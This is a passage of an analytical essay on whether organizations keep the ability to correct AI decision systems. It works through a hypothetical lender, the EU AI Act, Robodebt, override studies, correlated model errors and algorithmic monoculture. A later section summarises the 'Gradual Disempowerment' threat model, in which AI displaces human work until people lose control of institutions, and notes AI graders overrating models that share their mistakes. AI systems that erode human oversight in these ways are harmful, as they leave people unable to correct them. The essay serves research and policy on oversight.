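An officer might be competent when the lender installs its recommender but incompetent ten years later. This would arguably violate the Act. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively while it is in use, not only when it is new. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, and an officer who no longer understands boatyards lacks it.

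But neither article requires the lender to find out. The Act doesn't require officers to practice without the recommender, retake a test or show that they have recently caught a mistake. Article 14 also applies mainly to the provider, which can add a stop button and write clear instructions but can't keep a customer's staff in practice. And the law may require only competence in operating the system. An officer could pass a yearly course on the recommender's known limitations without knowing when boatyards make their money.

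Aviation law is much more specific. In Europe, pilots generally may not carry passengers unless they have made at least three takeoffs, approaches and landings in the previous 90 days. A similar rule for the lender might require each officer to have assessed a certain number of files unaided in the past quarter.

The 2026 amendments moved slightly in the opposite direction. Article 4 used to require organizations to take measures to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, the knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way. Organizations now only have to support the development of that literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organization and burdened smaller ones. The change probably makes little difference to erosion, because the duty concerned understanding AI rather than understanding lending,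 and the competence requirement for high-risk systems remains.

Courts will have to decide how much skill the Act requires human overseers to maintain, and they can't begin until its duties apply. Until then, the safest reading is that the Act requires oversight to stay effective but leaves organizations to detect when it no longer is.

### When oversight rules excuse bad systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that a weak oversight rule can be worse than none. Green examined 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or proposed laws, and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machines, requiring that people keep discretion to depart from an algorithm, and requiring that oversight be meaningful. People can easily satisfy the first by rubber-stamping the algorithm's output. The other two assume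 that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but Green finds that most research suggests they can't do this reliably. For instance, training doesn't eliminate automation bias, which is a problem for a law that relies on officers remaining aware of that bias.

Green's second point is that such policies make flawed systems easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether sentencing judges could use a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, but allowed it as long as judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's justification no longer holds.

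Oversight can also direct blame at the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed a bad investigation rather than the technology. The chief had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them a tool that was nearly always wrong. If a rejected boatyard complained, the lender could similarly blame the officer who signed the decision, even though that officer had only ten minutes per file.

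Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval. How much people decide would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. If the lender followed this approach, it might leave straightforward restaurant loans mostly to the recommender and boatyard loans entirely to officers, which would also keep those officers in practice.

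This argument differs from the argument about erosion because Green's overseers may never have been able to correct the algorithm, in which case relying on it didn't take that ability away. The Allegheny screeners were able to correct theirs, and Green acknowledges that study as an exception. If overseers start out with this ability but can lose it, evidence that oversight worked when an agency adopted an algorithm could be out of date a few years later. Under Green's proposal, the agency would then have to keep collecting evidence.

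### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that oversight can fail even when people know what is wrong. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated calculations to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The system followed a fixed rule and didn't learn from data, so most people today wouldn't call it AI.

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for the year. If the person didn't supply more detail, the system spread that total evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their total of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. The system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while they were out of work, and demand repayment of benefits they had been fully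 entitled to. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion in this way from more than 400,000 people.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023. Its findings make it possible to go through the four abilities in turn:

- Noticing: front-line staff warned managers that the debts were wrong, and an administrative tribunal repeatedly set debts aside.
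- Diagnosing: in 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. An outside law firm reached the same conclusion in 2018, but the department responsible for welfare policy left that advice in draft.
- Proposing an alternative: officials already had one, because staff had previously checked such cases by hand and could ask employers for the missing details.
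- Acting: the government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

The first three abilities were all present somewhere in the government, so this failure came mostly from unwillingness to correct the scheme. The scheme was expected to save a lot of money, and the Commission found that officials had misled the cabinet about whether it needed new legislation. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, those at the top lacked fitting intentions. The front-line staff who objected had fitting intentions and enough knowledge, but no power to stop the scheme.

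Robodebt is therefore poor evidence for erosion, and it counts against assuming that an organization that seems unable to correct itself must have lost the skill. More practice at assessing welfare claims would not have helped officials who already had the legal advice. Robodebt also partly counts against premise 5, because the correction eventually came from outside, through people who challenged their debts in court. But this took more than four years, and it worked because the debts arrived as letters that people could dispute. A boatyard that the lender wrongly refuses might never learn that the recommender used only its winter accounts.

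The department was also partly unable to check the cases, more because of a lack of staff than a lack of skill. Before the scheme, officials reviewed about 20,000 of these income discrepancies a year. By late 2016, the system was sending out about 20,000 notices a week. To check each case as it had before, the department would have needed roughly fifty times as many reviewers. The Commission concluded that removing people from the process had been a major cause of the harm.

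## Whether correction is worth keeping when the AI is usually right

If the recommender decides better than the officers, the lender gains when the officers stop overriding it. Whenever an officer and the recommender disagree about approving a loan, one of them is right. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overrides help only when the officer is right more than half the time. Suppose officers override 300 recommendations a year and are right in 100 of those cases. They fix 100 mistakes and make 200 new ones. If years of reliance led them to stop overriding, the lender would make 100 fewer mistakes a year and save the officers' time. The officers might then have lost a real skill without leaving the lender worse off.

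### Managers and judges who overrode recommendations

Studies of real overrides give this objection a lot of support. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 companies hiring for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work, where turnover was a constant problem. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but still let HR managers hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed longer. But some managers made more exceptions than others, choosing a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, and an increase of one standard deviation in these exceptions was associated with 6% to 7% shorter stays.

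To check whether those managers had seen something in the applicants that the test missed, Hoffman and colleagues compared higher-rated applicants whom managers passed over and hired in a later month with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. The greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be due to chance. The exceptions also didn't seem to bring in more productive workers.

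The data didn't include job offers, so an applicant rated green who turned down an offer looks the same as one the manager rejected. The managers also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues add that managers' judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs.

Bail judges do a more skilled job, but most of them did no better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. As with rejected loan applicants, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases more or less at random, and lenient judges released people whom stricter judges would have detained, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing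 outcomes. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges didn't look worse just for releasing more people.

Overrides increased the rate of missed court appearances or rearrest among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random.

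The successful judges seem to have stood out by making better use of information that the algorithm lacked. They were no more experienced than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often. In a survey, however, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's violent crime.

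If the lender's officers resembled these judges, the lender would do better to have nine in ten of them follow the recommender. It would do somewhat worse if the remaining tenth followed it too, but it couldn't identify those officers by their seniority or number of overrides.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages.

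| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

In one of the experiments, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, human correction can go from raising accuracy to lowering it, either because the recommender improves or because relying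 on it leaves its users out of practice.

More recent results are mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial from this year in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it did not clearly beat the AI alone. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), help from GPT-4o raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave its advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate.

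But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while people alone managed slightly more than a third. Even someone who always knew which of a team's AI systems to trust would have got only about three quarters right. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a list of legal requirements. The AI alone beat unassisted people on every requirement, but people working with it generally beat the AI alone and caught most of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages would predict the opposite.

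Feedback may explain some of the difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and finds that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When the AI explained its advice, the combination of people and AI tended to beat either alone if people got this feedback (*g* = 0.3, with wide uncertainty), but did worse than the better of the two if they didn't (*g* = −0.31). No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might be responsible. The lender's officers get little feedback, so they are closer to the group that got none.

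People can also add value without second-guessing a recommendation. *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, reports a field experiment with 70,000 job applicants in which either a recruiter or an AI voice agent conducted the interview, and recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. A lender could similarly let AI collect the boatyard's accounts and question its owner, and leave the loan decision to an officer.

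### Ordinary years and bad years

These studies mostly measure average accuracy over ordinary cases. A lender might accept slightly worse decisions in ordinary years for a better chance of recovering when something goes badly wrong, such as a data feed returning zeros or a change in how boatyards earn money.

Making decisions more accurate overall can mean correcting fewer of the AI's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people and AI. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the advice breaks the tie. Across ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, the alternative was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average. It was about 10 points more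 accurate when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

The reason is that people who received advice tended to stick to their first answer. They accepted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, and resisted incorrect advice 80% of the time. This did more harm than good overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, resisting advice this often would start to do more good than harm once the AI was wrong in more than about 47% of cases. A fault that made the lender's recommender wrong about most seasonal businesses could therefore reverse the ranking for those businesses, while separate judgments still looked better on average. However, separate judgments also keep people in practice.

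People don't necessarily correct an AI system when it fails. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on difficult questions that the AI had got right. The gain was small on those it had got wrong, and could have been due to chance.

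Some evidence suggests that people do better when they disagree strongly. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies, in which small adjustments to algorithmic sales forecasts tended to make them worse, while large ones tended to improve them. The lender could follow the recommender on close calls and allow overrides only when an officer sees a large error or the same error in many files. This would prevent many bad overrides while preserving the lender's ability to make good ones.

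### What the capacity is worth

Whether to pay for this ability depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the chance of a serious fault in a given year, and *L* the loss if nobody does anything about it. Let *d*₁ be the share of that loss the lender would avert if it kept its capacity to correct, *d*₀ the share it would avert without it, and *C* the yearly cost of keeping it. That cost includes any bad overrides as well as salaries. The capacity is worth keeping if

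*p* × *L* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀) > *C*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a fault that would cost the lender $40 million. Officers who can diagnose the fault would avert 70% of the loss. Without them, the lender would avert 20%, because defaults and complaints would eventually expose the problem. The officers' ability to diagnose the fault is then worth 0.05 × $40 million × (0.7 − 0.2), or $1 million a year.

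This value falls in proportion to *p*. If an officer costs $150,000 a year and review times are as assumed earlier, reviewing a file unaided costs about $240 more than signing off on a recommendation. The last column shows how many unaided reviews the lender could justify paying for.

| Yearly chance of a serious fault | Value of the capacity per year | Unaided reviews this would pay for |
|---|---|---|
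| 5% | $1,000,000 | 4,150 |
| 2% | $400,000 | 1,660 |
| 1% | $200,000 | 830 |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 80 |

At a fault rate of 0.1%, the lender could justify fewer than two unaided reviews a week, which might keep one officer in practice but not a team. If faults are that rare and no larger than assumed here, the objection is right, and the lender should give up most of its capacity to correct the AI.

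The lender will have trouble finding out how rare serious faults are. If the chance of one is 5% a year, the lender still has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without any. If it is 1% a year, that figure rises to 90%. A decade without a serious fault is therefore only weak evidence that the lender is in the third row of the table rather than the first. The lender can also infer little from high accuracy on ordinary files about how the system would behave if its inputs broke or its market changed.

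The loss may also grow as the system improves. A lender that trusts its recommender may use it for bigger loans and check it less often, so a fault does more damage before anyone notices. If *p* fell from 5% to 0.5% while *L* rose from $40 million to $400 million, the capacity would still be worth $1 million a year. It would be worth more to a lender if such a loss would bankrupt it.

The calculation also treats each year separately, as though the lender could drop the capacity now and restore it as soon as the risk rose. If rebuilding it would take ten years, the lender has to consider the risk over all ten. And a lender with a legal duty of oversight must keep some capacity whatever the result.

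The hardest number to estimate is probably *d*₁ − *d*₀. The studies of managers and judges suggest it could be close to zero in some organizations, because many people's overrides add nothing. But those studies measured overrides one case at a time. Someone who is bad at predicting which individual applicants will repay might still notice that the recommender has started refusing every boatyard.

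### When other AI systems do the correcting

The lender could also raise *d*₀ by having a second AI system check the first. This would be cheap enough to do for all 10,000 files, and it would leave less for the officers to add. How well this works depends largely on whether the two systems make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model was used to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

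Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how much this matters. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *a* and *b*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

*ab* + *r*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)].

If one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%, both miss 0.5% when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' text answers, both miss 2.1%. If the weaker checker misses every false claim the better one misses, both miss 5%, and the weaker checker catches nothing the better one didn't. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed how often both were wrong.

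Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. At the lender, this would expose a checker that rated the same boatyard both more and less likely than average to default, but not two checkers that consistently mistook winter losses for a sign of trouble.

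Newer and better models still seem to make many of the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. Hossain and colleagues calculate that the three judges provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models.

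A large panel of models can also produce the right answer without selecting it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

People may be more useful than additional AI models as an independent check. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes on questions about the meaning of sentences, and that panels of people were worth about twice as many. But Kohli counted as correct whatever most of 100 people had answered, so this measure can't detect mistakes that most people share. Better evidence comes from a study of more than 40,000 medical diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical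 diagnoses*. Groups containing both people and AI systems did best because the two made different kinds of errors.

An AI checker that shares many of the recommender's blind spots still catches some mistakes, and may catch more than a tired officer would, so the lender should probably have one. Officers can add a different view of the same file, but that is the first thing the lender loses if they learn what they know about boatyards from the recommender.

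### Good predictions of the wrong thing

A second AI system won't help if both systems predict something the organization no longer wants, or never wanted. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak argues that AI often makes organizations' decisions less rational even as its predictions improve. One reason is that a system needs a measurable target, which rarely matches the organization's goal.

Jemielniak's main example is a healthcare algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It selected patients for extra care using their expected costs as a stand-in for their needs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed and could select the wrong people even when it predicted costs very well.

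Suppose a lender's owners decide that it should help sound local employers survive bad years. Its AI recommender, trained to predict default within twelve months, is as accurate as before, but some of the refusals it recommends now conflict with the lender's purpose. Measuring accuracy won't reveal this conflict, and predicting default more accurately won't make it less likely. Head office can change the recommender's target without knowing anything about local businesses, but someone has to notice the conflict first. Loan officers who understand the businesses they refuse are well placed to do so.

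Evidence on overrides is also harder to interpret when decisions serve more than one goal. Angelova and colleagues could score judges fairly because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. A loan officer who approves a risky boatyard may be serving a goal that the default rate doesn't capture, or may be acting on a personal fondness for boats. The lender needs some way to tell the difference.

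### Real organizations as the standard

Jemielniak describes three other ways AI undermines organizations: automation bias, loss of context, and less willingness to question their own assumptions. These make organizations worse at detecting when their systems mislead them. Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, replies that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealized human organization. Real organizations often fix errors without asking whether their goals are right. NASA's own routines suppressed warnings before the Challenger disaster, with no AI involved. Przegalinska reads the healthcare case as an argument for better targets and stricter audits, and adds that people can sometimes examine an algorithm's decisions more easily than a colleague's. Przegalinska considers the evidence mixed on whether people and AI together learn better or worse than people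 alone, which is the fair comparison.

Przegalinska is right about the comparison, and the same point applies to the case for preserving the capacity to correct. In the condition above, *d*₁ has to describe the lender's actual officers. If they had turned down boatyards out of prejudice for twenty years before the lender adopted the recommender, the lender has little to protect, and it might learn more from auditing the recommender than it ever learned from them.

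An organization's ability to correct an AI can decline even if it was never very good. If its officers would once have caught half of all serious faults but catch only a fifth after ten years of relying on AI, the organization has lost something valuable. Neither Jemielniak nor Przegalinska compares similar organizations with and without long reliance on AI, so neither settles whether this happens.

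## When many organizations rely on the same few models

A lender that can no longer correct its recommender may still learn of a mistake from someone else. If the boatyard gets a loan from another lender and repays it, the first lender has evidence that its refusal was wrong. This can happen only if the second lender assesses the boatyard differently.

### Correction from outside

Several outside bodies could expose the lender's mistake about winter losses, but each could also fail to if it consulted a similar model.

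| Outside body | How it could expose the mistake | How similar models could prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lender | It lends to boatyards, and they repay | Its recommender refuses the same boatyards |
| Regulator | It notices that one lender refuses far more boatyards than others | All lenders refuse boatyards at the same rate |
| Auditor | It reassesses a sample of files | It reassesses them with a similar model |
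| Court | It hears a complaint from a refused owner | The owner asks a similar model about the refusal and decides not to complain |
| Press | It reports that sound businesses can't borrow | A journalist asks a similar model, which finds the refusals reasonable |

Suppose each of the five has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake in a given year. If their chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will notice it. If they all rely on one model's assessment of boatyards, that chance could be as low as 30%. Using different vendors would only partly solve this, because their models make many of the same errors.

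Some outside correction doesn't depend on a model. People who received false Robodebt demands knew what they had earned, and a lender's losses appear in its accounts whatever software it uses. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. A regulator could inspect one loan model instead of hundreds, and a single repair would reach every lender. But the regulator would first have to suspect a problem, and it might not if all the lenders' decisions looked alike.

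Hedden and Raghavan also answer the common worry that a shared algorithm will shut more people out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without a job whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. They think lending is roughly similar, since lenders have a certain amount of money to lend. This argument seems less convincing for loans to boatyards. An employer with a vacancy usually has to hire someone, but a lender that refuses every boatyard can lend the money to restaurants or buy government bonds.

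### Two firms and one ranking

Sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when the algorithm is better than anything it replaces and nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this with a model of hiring.

For example, suppose the lender and a rival each want to hire one loan officer from the same three applicants. One applicant is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its list who is still available. Each firm can assess the applicants itself or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same ranking to both. The vendor's algorithm is slightly more accurate (the figures are invented):

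| Where the outstanding applicant is ranked | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own assessment | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| The vendor's algorithm | 65% | 23% | 12% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. They miss the outstanding applicant whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which is 12% of the time.

If both firms make their own assessments, the first to choose misses the outstanding applicant 40% of the time. When it does, the other firm chooses between that applicant and an ordinary one. It chooses wrongly if it ranked the outstanding applicant last (15%), or second to the ordinary applicant who is still available (half of 25%). The second firm therefore errs in 27.5% of those cases, so both firms miss the outstanding applicant only 11% of the time.

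The firms would therefore do better using their own assessments, but neither has a reason to stick to them. The table shows the lender's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Rival makes its own assessment | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Lender makes its own assessment | 44.5% | 42.7% |
| Lender uses the algorithm | 47.8% | 44.0% |

Each lender does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it, and each ends up with a 44% chance instead of 44.5%.

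Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if two conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own assessments are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must be better on average than the second person on the same list. This gives the firm that chooses second a reason to want its own list. Second, that firm must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

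Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others don't. In one that doesn't, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same algorithm as its competitor than relying on its own equally accurate assessment.

The size of the loss varies widely. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less when both use the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. But if some workers cost more than they produce, sharing the algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss. In one standard model, the loss can be unlimited, though Kleinberg and Raghavan advise caution about that model because its ranking errors don't depend on how much the candidates differ in quality. A much better algorithm removes the problem. In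 the example above, an algorithm would be good enough if it ranked the outstanding applicant last less than 11% of the time.

Later work with other models is more reassuring about average decisions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most welfare that a hiring market of this kind can lose and concludes that sharing an algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to welfare overall. Hedden and Raghavan model firms that can choose their own sources of information. They report that the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach, and that the gap can be much smaller.

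They also simulated an algorithm that averages all the firms' separate assessments. It chose better candidates than the firms did separately, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. But the average depends on the quality of the separate assessments. An algorithm can pool the judgment of loan officers at fifty lenders only if those lenders still employ officers who have independent judgment.

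Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration most compelling. In their simulations, people always take whichever of two options has the better record so far, which exposes them to the hot stove effect. Given enough time, society is more likely to identify the better option if people belong to separate groups that each see only their own records. But they also cite research in which a few people with unusual tastes, or a liking for risk, explore enough for everyone. If the same is true of lenders, a few of them could prevent the problem by continuing to try lending to boatyards, as long as the others could see the results.

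### Gradual disempowerment

The firms in these models would like to make fewer mistakes. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the worry is that institutions will have less reason to care about mistakes that harm people. The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
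2. People keep these systems responsive partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both sources of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread to the rest.
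6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect what happens.

The clearest example of how the second premise is supposed to work is the state. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content. It also needs officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar change if most tax revenue comes from AI and AI does most of the state's work.

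The same thing could happen on a small scale at the lender. If it needs 17 officers to review its applications, it has to take some notice when they object to a policy, but if it needs only one to sign off on them, it can replace anyone who objects. The lender would then be less likely to act on what its officers know about boatyards. This is different from erosion, because the officers might still know as much as they ever did. However, an institution that needs its people may still not listen to them. The Australian government ignored its own staff's warnings about Robodebt for years.

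Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why states, markets and culture may fail to keep one another in check. First, influence between these systems can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape policy and public attitudes. Second, a healthy system can be overloaded when it is used to control another. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost their wages to AI, people would depend on the state while it no longer depended on their taxes. Third, the same incentives to replace people apply in all the systems, so there may be no healthy one left to restrain the others.

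Critics have mostly disputed the last premise. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that most people may lose power but disputes that everyone will. The author argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the people who own capital, and AI systems that serve their owners' interests would warn them of any threat to their position. The author guesses that a catastrophe for everyone in which AI does what its users want is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its users want. A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* also finds the argument for concentration of power more robust.

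David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, replied in an interview published by Robert Wiblin by comparing today's owners with the English aristocrats who had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings likewise went from absolute power to being figureheads. These examples show that people at the top can gradually lose their position, but not that everyone can lose, because other people took over the aristocrats' wealth and the kings' power.

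Another criticism is that well-designed AI would strengthen people. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that AI which accepts correction would work like part of its user, as an artificial leg does. The paper responds that each system could do exactly what its user asked while the economy moved away from what people want. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further, suggesting that handing decisions to AI with good aims could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

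The post also argues that a gradual problem gives society time to understand it and respond. That is true of many gradual problems, but it assumes that institutions will still be able to notice, diagnose and correct them, which is the ability that delegation might erode. It also matters little to the boatyard's owner whether AI or a few rich people end up in control, because either way an ordinary person who spots a mistake has less power to get it fixed.

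### When a model repeats people's beliefs back to them

Institutions could also lose the differences of opinion that expose mistakes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which an AI system learns from its users' beliefs while the users learn from its answers.

Suppose fifty lenders are estimating how many boatyards repay their loans, and all of them consult the same model. Each lender gives the model an estimate based partly on its own evidence. The model combines the fifty estimates and returns the result, which each lender treats as new evidence even though its own estimate is already part of it. Each lender then becomes more confident and reports this to the model, which includes it in what it tells the others.

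Whether this does lasting harm depends on how much the lenders and the model trust each other. Let *n* be the number of users, *λ*₁ the weight the model gives each user's stated certainty, and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives the model's. If

*n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1,

the group becomes ever more certain of a false answer. Otherwise its beliefs approach the truth. If the model gives each of the fifty lenders a weight of 0.05 and they give it a weight of 0.5, the product is 1.25 and they will lock in an error. If they reduce their trust in it to 0.3, the product is 0.75 and they will eventually get the right answer.

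The lenders in this example keep collecting new evidence, but above the threshold, repeated opinions build up faster than evidence does. The main assumption is that nobody corrects for the repetition. A lender that knew the model's answer included its own estimate could subtract that estimate. Qiu and colleagues also note that AI systems can learn from sources other than people's opinions, and that people check facts. A loan model that learned only from repayment records wouldn't create this loop.

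### Knowledge collapse

People may stop producing the knowledge that everyone uses, even if nobody repeats anyone else's errors. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how seasonal businesses work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as this boatyard's accounts. An officer who studies the boatyard learns about the case and adds a little to the industry's knowledge of seasonal businesses. The officer is rewarded for getting the case right, while nearly all the benefit of the general knowledge goes to other people.

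When an AI system gives good advice about particular cases, officers gain less from studying those cases themselves. They then study less, so they add less to general knowledge, which also goes out of date as the world changes. With less general knowledge to build on, they gain even less from studying a case.

The size of this effect depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists measure as an elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by 10%, and at an elasticity of 4, by about a third.

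- If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a single stable level and can recover from any low point above zero. That level still falls as the AI gets more accurate.
- If it is above 4, general knowledge can fall past a point of no return and then disappear. Once the AI is accurate enough, it disappears wherever it starts.

In both cases, more accurate advice makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator might deliberately make the advice less precise. By contrast, better ways of sharing what people learn always make people better off in the model.

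The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge. The basic model also assumes that AI doesn't create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this in an extension, where general knowledge falls to a low level but not to zero. They accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the answers, as in formal proofs. Lending decisions are harder to check, because it may take years to find out whether a boatyard will repay.

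Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has estimated the crucial elasticity. It probably varies between fields, since professional standards can keep people studying even when it no longer benefits them. They add that people might use the time they save to work on harder problems and so produce more general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes the model for having no overlapping generations. At a real lender, an experienced officer may go on teaching new officers for twenty years.

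### What researchers have observed

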